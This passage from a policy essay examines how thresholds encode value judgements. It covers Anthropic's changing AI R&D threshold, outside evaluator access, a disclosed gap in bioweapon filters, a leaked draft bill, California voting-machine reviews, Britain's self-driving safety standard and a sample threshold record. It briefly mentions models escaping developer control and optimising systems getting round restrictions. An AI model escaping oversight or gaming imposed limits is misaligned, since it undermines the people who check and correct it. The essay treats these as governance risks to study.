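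Crossing the threshold would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing its models. The policy would have required an outside review of the full risk report if the public version was heavily redacted. It requires a delay in development only in limited circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. If Anthropic had wrongly concluded that the threshold had been crossed, it would have lost some time and privacy. Missing a real crossing would have left the public with less warning of a change that Anthropic itself considers dangerous.

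### How the threshold changed between versions

| Date | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; the test becomes two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | Makes clear that progress has to double, not researchers' productivity |
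| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but the overall rate stays constant or falls |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold. The July change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report.

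These dates don't show that the company moved the line to avoid crossing it, and the July change has a sensible rationale. Suppose a chip shortage would halve the rate of progress, but AI doubles it back to the old level. Anthropic argues that if the two effects keep offsetting each other, progress may continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process. But in that case researchers would already depend heavily on AI, and progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended. People who understood this could still disagree about whether such a case deserves a warning.

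The April and July changes both made the threshold harder to reach than the earlier wording naturally suggested. Other changes increased oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of risk reports.

The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold more than it changed the threshold itself. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy such a model only with the required safeguards in place. GovAI notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations alone.

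The biological weapons threshold has no comparable number. Anthropic asks whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed with the same verdict for Mythos 5.2 but complained that the company had not explained what score would have changed it. In one exercise, graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An outsider can't tell whether a 4 would have triggered the threshold or whether it would have taken an 8.

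### Why developers want to keep these choices

Anthropic says it doesn't fix its tests in advance because the most accurate ones change too often for its board to practically approve each one beforehand, and an old test may miss a new danger or raise needless alarms. This is a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark into a statute, but a much weaker one for letting a company decide how much risk other people should bear, because that question doesn't change each time the tests improve.

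Competition is the main reason for the February rewrite. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and careful ones would lose influence. The company hasn't yet faced this situation but considers it likely. A company acting alone may well face this problem, but a rule that bound every developer would reduce it. Anthropic accepts this in its policy and says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably oversight by third parties, who would decide which safety arguments are adequate.

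Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. Details of how a company trains its models could help rivals catch up, and some safety evidence can't be separated from those details.

### What can outside evaluators see?

Access varies widely, even for one evaluator at one company. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. METR was unpaid and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it.

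METR saw far more when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

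The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. This is better than undisclosed editing, but readers who doubt METR's estimate can't check much of the evidence behind it.

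Outside review has still made a difference. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report's evidence did not adequately show this. METR based its own view partly on tests it had run. It also questioned the use of survey answers in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys.

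Governments have some access too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2, and the system card has a section on the results. In August 2024 its US counterpart signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. An institute that depends on a developer's consent can warn the government about a model, but it can't easily insist on a different threshold.

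Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's policy lists such filters among its main safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but outsiders learned of it only because the company chose to tell them.

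### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

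The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.

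Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that this is a serious risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

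The word "imminent" may matter even more. A company's thresholds are supposed to give a warning while there is still time to prepare, so a model could cross one long before anybody could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy, which favours having third parties judge whether a developer's argument is good enough.

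One argument for involving a court is that a judge would make it harder for a government to use a power to block models against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks fear of such abuse explains the draft, since the current administration has already targeted Anthropic. He also thinks the draft has better provisions on security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act. But a bill could protect companies from political abuse without leaving the evaluators unlicensed.

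Anthropic at first defended the substance of its draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that a spokesperson described the bill as reflecting proposals the company had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after several days of criticism, the company told lawmakers that the wording of the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. No revised text appears to be public yet, and the draft remains a company proposal, not a bill before Congress.

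## What would bring these choices into public debate, and has it worked anywhere?

The public could read Anthropic's draft bill only because Politico published it. Several scholars have proposed ways to make openness routine, so that people can learn about and debate a threshold that affects them without waiting for a leak. In practice, California examines voting machines in public, and Britain has begun to consult on how safe a self-driving car must be.

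### Mulligan and Bamberger's four rules

The 2018 article *Saving Governance-By-Design* proposes four rules for anyone who uses technology to carry out policy. Applied to the melanoma app, they would mean roughly this:

1. *Design with modesty and restraint.* A hospital should be able to change the alarm setting, because no single setting suits every place.
2. *Privilege human and public rights.* The provider should measure misses on dark skin even if the overall score is excellent.
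3. *Equip regulators.* The authority needs staff who can work out what a setting of 0.1 implies, and the power to object to it.
4. *Keep policymaking public.* People should learn that the setting involves a political choice while they can still influence it.

Mulligan and Bamberger later found examples of these rules in the Biden administration's work on AI. Mulligan worked on technology policy in the White House in 2023 and 2024, so she is partly judging her own colleagues' work.

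Their best example of restraint concerns *model weights*, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, to study the risks and benefits of letting developers publish weights. Until then, the debate had been mostly about weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA invited written comments and held public meetings, which raised other concerns such as competition and research. In July 2024 it advised against restrictions for the time being, but told the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

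The public therefore discussed a design choice before the government made it. But this was a single question that many companies and researchers already cared about, which is rarely true of a setting in an app.

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the government's own use of AI. Before an agency used AI in ways that affected people's rights, it had to test the system in realistic conditions, assess its likely impact and consult the communities concerned. It also had to describe the system in plain language in a public list. The guidance applied to each use of a system, not just to the underlying model. This makes sense for thresholds, because a false alarm does a benefit claimant very little harm if it leads to a phone call but a great deal if it stops a payment.

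These measures require staff time and money. The administration hired more than 200 people through its technology recruitment programmes by the end of July 2024. Its guidance on the skills that AI staff need included "values-driven design".

None of this produced a number for how much risk is tolerable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, which explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A 2024 federal rule on health care requires hospitals and insurers to take "reasonable steps" against discrimination by their AI tools, so someone still has to decide which steps are reasonable. Mulligan and Bamberger defend this approach, arguing that each field's regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable there. This division of labour is sensible if the regulators do make that decision.

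Much of the work did not outlast the Biden administration. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its agenda. The Office of Management and Budget replaced its guidance, although Mulligan and Bamberger note that the new version includes key aspects of NIST's framework. NIST wrote that framework under a 2020 statute, while the recruitment drive rested on Biden's order. A duty to disclose thresholds would probably also last longer if Congress wrote it into law.

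### Tools that show how a car makes the trade-off

Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that measure how a car's software handles conflicting information, including how far its sensors disagree and for how long. Before cars are sold, NHTSA could use the measurements to write standards for resolving such conflicts. After a crash, it could use them to decide whether to seek a recall. The tools would also make it harder for a company to blame an ordinary software bug on the unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and speed.

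Facebook has built something similar to detect inaccuracies in its own distributed system. Checking every request for data would slow such a system too much, so one option is to check a random sample. Sampling works better for a website, where the same error may recur thousands of times a day, than for a car, where the critical half-second may occur only once.

Logging takes up computing power, which slows the car's decisions. If it delayed each decision by a twentieth of a second, a car travelling at 25 mph would go another 56 centimetres before it braked. A detailed log helps crash victims prove what happened, but the added delay might cause a few more crashes. How much to log is therefore also a techno-normative choice, and Cooper and Levy want standards for it before cars go on sale.

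Cooper and Levy's proposal would require research, extra computing in every car and stronger powers for NHTSA. Opponents of checks before sale have long argued that such checks hold back innovation. Cooper and Levy reply that manufacturers' legal duty to build safe cars encouraged innovations such as seat belts and airbags. These examples suggest that safety duties and innovation are compatible, but they give little indication of how much this particular duty would cost.

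A more serious weakness is that the tools would inform regulators, not pedestrians. Unless NHTSA published what it learned, the decision would pass from a company's engineers to the agency's, still without public debate.

### Disclosure that lets someone else choose

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) propose *ethical disclosure by default* for the EU's AI Act. They argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions. If these bodies merely record what people already agree on, the hard questions pass to the companies. Under their proposal, standards would instead specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that local stakeholders have the information they need to decide.

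For the melanoma app, such a standard could require the provider to publish the misses and false alarms at several settings, with separate figures for each skin type, rather than set 80% recall as sufficient. A hospital would then pick a setting before using the app. The extra testing would cost little, because the model has already scored every photograph and the engineers only have to count the results again at each setting. Finding enough patients of each skin type would cost much more.

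But a hospital that is short of dermatologists may choose a setting to keep its waiting list down, and patients in the next town may get a different standard of care. The hospital is still arguably better placed to choose than a software company, because it knows its patients and staff numbers and usually answers to a health authority, but it would have to tell patients what it chose.

The proposal works less well for robotaxis. The company that writes the software often runs the cars too, so there is no independent buyer to set conditions that protect pedestrians. A city could set them only if the law allowed it.

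### Lawyers and engineers drafting together

Lawyers and engineers could write the technical requirement together before anyone designs the test, which would address Bamberger's complaint about poor communication between their fields. For Article 15, the lawyer could explain which interests the word "appropriate" is meant to protect, and the engineer could show how many patients the app would miss at each setting. They would then record their reasoning and any question they can't resolve through law or engineering.

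*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), from a group based at Georgetown University, proposes something close to this for US agencies. Agencies would employ permanent teams from fields such as computer science, behavioural science and ethics, who would help define a problem at the start instead of giving brief advice later. The main cost is salaries, and companies pay AI specialists far more than governments do.

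Joint drafting by lawyers and engineers is useful because it can reveal the political question early, but neither is elected, so somebody with a public mandate then has to answer it. Cohen and colleagues accept that experts should "serve, listen to, and collaborate with the public".

### Numbers that an agency can adjust

The Georgetown group would also let agencies impose *design requirements*, which are binding specifications for digital products. The Federal Trade Commission brings cases one at a time against companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel. It could instead limit how many clicks any company can require to cancel. It would test the limit on a small scale, then make it compulsory and revise it as evidence came in. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same process for a cap on how often people can repost a message.

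For systems too complex to control through their design alone, the group proposes *continuous adversarial testing*, in which experts repeatedly try to make a product fail. A company would have to notify the regulator before it launched a system, put it to a new use or changed it significantly. Government staff and approved researchers from universities and civil society would test the system at that point and again after release. They would not issue a seal of approval, because buyers might think the testers had checked for every risk.

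Bringing these choices into public debate would delay launches, and it would require the government to pay for testing and Congress to rewrite the law on how agencies make rules. Cohen and colleagues cite a government study of 16 rules that took about four years on average and nearly 14 in the slowest case. Current law also discourages experiments. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that would have tested different fee structures.

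Faster rules could mean less public debate, though. Cohen and colleagues would let agencies postpone dealing with industry's objections until a later round, and an agency could also postpone dealing with a patients' group's objections. A new administration could loosen a limit as quickly as the last one tightened it. Cohen and colleagues respond that agencies must still listen to the public, and that regular revisions give critics several chances to present new evidence.

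*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also proposes specified consequences for officials who depart significantly from their public mandates, and a commission to improve what agencies tell the public. Until such safeguards exist, slow rulemaking with a proper comment period may be the more public way to set a number.

### What happened with voting machines?

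Election law also contains general terms that a machine has to apply. Many US states tell officials to count a ballot according to the voter's intent, but a scanner needs a threshold for how dark a mark must be. The scanner misses faint votes if the threshold is too high and may count a smudge as a vote if it is too low.

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave states money to replace old voting equipment. Many counties bought touch-screen machines, some of which kept no paper record of each vote. Until a federal agency took over certification in 2007, vendors paid private laboratories to test the machines against national guidelines, and the laboratories generally kept their reports confidential. Where state law provided for a recount, a paperless machine could only report its stored totals again. By choosing that design, vendors had in effect decided what a recount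 was, usually without legislative debate.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine three voting systems that the state had already certified for use in its elections, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Separate teams studied the documents, the source code and accessibility for disabled voters, while "red teams" tried to break in (Wagner, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*). Bishop (2007) concluded in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams had shown they could compromise the security of all three systems. Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), who worked on the team that read Sequoia's source code, found significant security weaknesses throughout that system.

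Critics called the attacks unrealistic. Bishop acknowledged that the teams made no assumptions about precautions that vendors or counties might take, such as locks and seals. But in a reply quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who took part, said the code reviews had shown that the red teams succeeded because the machines' built-in security did not work properly.

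The work was also hurried. EFF, a digital rights group, says the review began on 31 May and the code reports came out on 2 August. UCSB, the university whose security group attacked the Sequoia machines, says that test took a little over four weeks. The teams may well have missed some flaws, but the short schedule doesn't invalidate the ones they found.

Bowen acted on the results. According to documents listed by the California Secretary of State, the state withdrew its approval of a fourth system, InkaVote Plus, on 3 August 2007, published reports on its code and security on 2 October, held a public hearing on 26 November and approved it again, with conditions, on 2 January 2008.

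One of Bowen's new rules required counties to hand-count the votes from 10% of precincts if a contest was closer than half a percentage point. San Diego County sued, and in 2008 a state appeals court ruled against Bowen. Although she had opened the machines to outside experts, she had adopted this rule without the public notice and comment that California requires for regulations. The law gave the county a way to challenge this public threshold, but no similar procedure applies to a number that a company picks for itself.

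### How California reviews voting machines today

California counties may not use a voting system, or a modified version of one, until the state approves it. According to the California Secretary of State, officials review the documents and the full source code, try to break into the system, and test it under election-like conditions. They also hire their own experts to test accessibility, whereas the federal process relies on results the vendor supplies. Every review includes a public hearing and a comment period.

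The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, in a version current to January 2015, requires a vendor to hand over every option setting, a list of known defects, and details of its financial ties to component makers. The vendor pays for the examination through a state trust account, much as factories in the Gujarat experiment paid into a central fund. State staff have 30 days after testing to report on whether the system materially affects matters such as accuracy, privacy, security and voters' convenience.

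Of these examples, this one comes closest to a working model. The state sees the settings, chooses the testers and must hear from the public before it decides. But it receives the source code under a confidentiality agreement, so a voter at the hearing has to rely on what is in the reports. The rules don't require the staff to explain a particular threshold, such as how dark a mark must be to count.

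Los Angeles County designed its own ballot-marking machines instead of buying them. Election Law Blog reported that computer scientists and campaigners thought the machines were not secure enough to certify. The state still certified them in January 2020, but required the county to offer a paper ballot that voters could mark by hand, so those who doubted the machines could avoid them.

Certification can cost up to $1 million, according to an opinion article in CalMatters (2026). Established vendors can recover this through licence fees, but it is a serious obstacle for VotingWorks, a non-profit whose system is open source (anyone can read its code). Only three major vendors remain. The article advocates open-source voting, so it may overemphasize the cost, but the problem is plausible. A state could reduce this obstacle by paying for the review of any system whose code is public.

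Public review has not made American voting machines safe in general. In *The Right to Vote Securely*, Park describes serious flaws in equipment across the country, and machines that shipped with basic safeguards turned off. She says it is unclear whether current law requires anyone to fix even the worst flaws. California's experience shows that a state can expose such problems and attach conditions to a sale, but there is much less evidence that ordinary voters there have changed a technical setting.

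### How safe must a self-driving car be in Britain?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses how safe automated vehicles must be, a question that US law has left open. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers must consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety, and then put the statement before Parliament.

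Whether a self-driving car counts as safe enough depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers as a whole injure 100 people over a certain distance, while careful and competent drivers injure 60. Self-driving cars that injured 80 over the same distance would be safer than the average driver, and would prevent injuries if they replaced drivers at random. They would still fail the British test. The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, and Parliament decided that beating that average was not enough. A strict test protects people from mediocre software, but it could also delay cars that would have saved lives.

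The government asked the public for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025. At that time it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the principles work in practice.

"Careful and competent" is still a general phrase. Someone has to decide which drivers count, how to compare a few deaths with many small injuries, and whether a car may be worse for cyclists if it is better for everyone else. If the principles leave these questions open, the manufacturers will answer them. Even a detailed statement would not specify how long the software may wait before it brakes.

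The British approach still has the advantage that critics can compare a company's results with a goal Parliament has debated. The Act also requires ministers to monitor the cars and report every year on how they perform. A pedestrians' group could use those reports to argue that the principles are too weak, which is hard to do in the United States because it has no agreed level of safety.

### Practical limits

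US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, even after a company has given them to a regulator. The exemption is reasonable for source code but harder to justify for a threshold, because a rival learns almost nothing from the number 0.1 without the model that produces the scores. A company can also publish how many people its system misses without revealing how the system works. California's arrangement, in which officials read the code in confidence and the public reads the findings, is a workable compromise.

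Keeping the test cases secret would make it harder for a company to cheat as Volkswagen did. But a machine learning system that optimises for one goal can get around a restriction without anyone intending it. If an agency capped the reposting of messages, for instance, a recommendation system might learn to spread the same messages another way. The agency would then have to measure how far messages spread, as well as check whether the company obeyed the cap.

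A car has thousands of settings, too many for any public body to debate one by one. A public body could ask for records of only the techno-normative choices, but settings interact, so those that work together belong in the same record. For example, a record of Uber's one-second pause would have misled readers if it had left out the limit on how fast braking could build up.

Holding more hearings could make a decision less balanced. Few people will attend a hearing about a mole-checking app, and those who do may not be typical. Cohen and colleagues describe how broadband companies secretly organised a comment campaign against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. They also point out that extra stages of consultation can favour companies, which can afford lawyers and experts at each one.

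An agency can reduce this problem by approaching the people a threshold affects, paying their expenses and showing them concrete results, as the Census Bureau did with its sample data. It should also judge comments by their reasons instead of counting them. Even if nobody comments, a journalist, a court or a patient challenging the decision can use the published record later.

### A one-page record for one threshold

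A public record of a threshold can be short, as in the example below for the melanoma app. It reuses the figures for systems A and B as the low and high settings and adds a middle one. All the details are invented.

| Entry | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Product and use | An app that checks photographs of moles and tells adults whether to see a doctor |
| Choice | The score above which the app raises an alarm |
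| Results for 10,000 users, 20 of whom have melanoma | Low setting: 1 miss, 998 false alarms. Middle setting: 4 misses, 400 false alarms. High setting: 8 misses, 100 false alarms |
| Decision | The middle setting |
| Value judgement | A miss is worse than 75 false alarms but not as bad as 199 |
| Who bears the errors | Patients with a missed melanoma; healthy users who worry or have needless operations; other patients, who wait while a dermatologist spends about 17 days on the people flagged |
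| Uncertainty | The app caught 16 of 20 melanomas, so its true recall could be anywhere from 56% to 94% |
| Known gaps | Too few melanomas on dark skin to measure misses separately |
| Who decided | The company's medical director, on 1 March |
| Who commented | A patients' group wanted the low setting; two hospitals wanted the high one |
| Reply to the comments | The low setting would more than double the demand for appointments; the high one would miss twice as many melanomas |
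| Confidential material | The model and the test photographs, which the regulator can inspect |
| Next review | After 12 months, or as soon as results for dark skin are available |

Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches four more melanomas and adds 300 false alarms, or 75 for each extra melanoma. Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches three more and adds 598 false alarms, or about 199 each. By choosing the middle setting, the provider made a value judgement that 75 false alarms for each extra melanoma were acceptable and about 199 were not.

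A company could still choose the setting for commercial reasons and invent a medical justification afterwards. The figures for the rejected settings make this riskier, because anyone can check whether the stated reasons fit them. Without seeing the code, the patients' group could argue that a missed melanoma is worse than 199 needless appointments, and the hospitals could reply by pointing to the length of their waiting lists.
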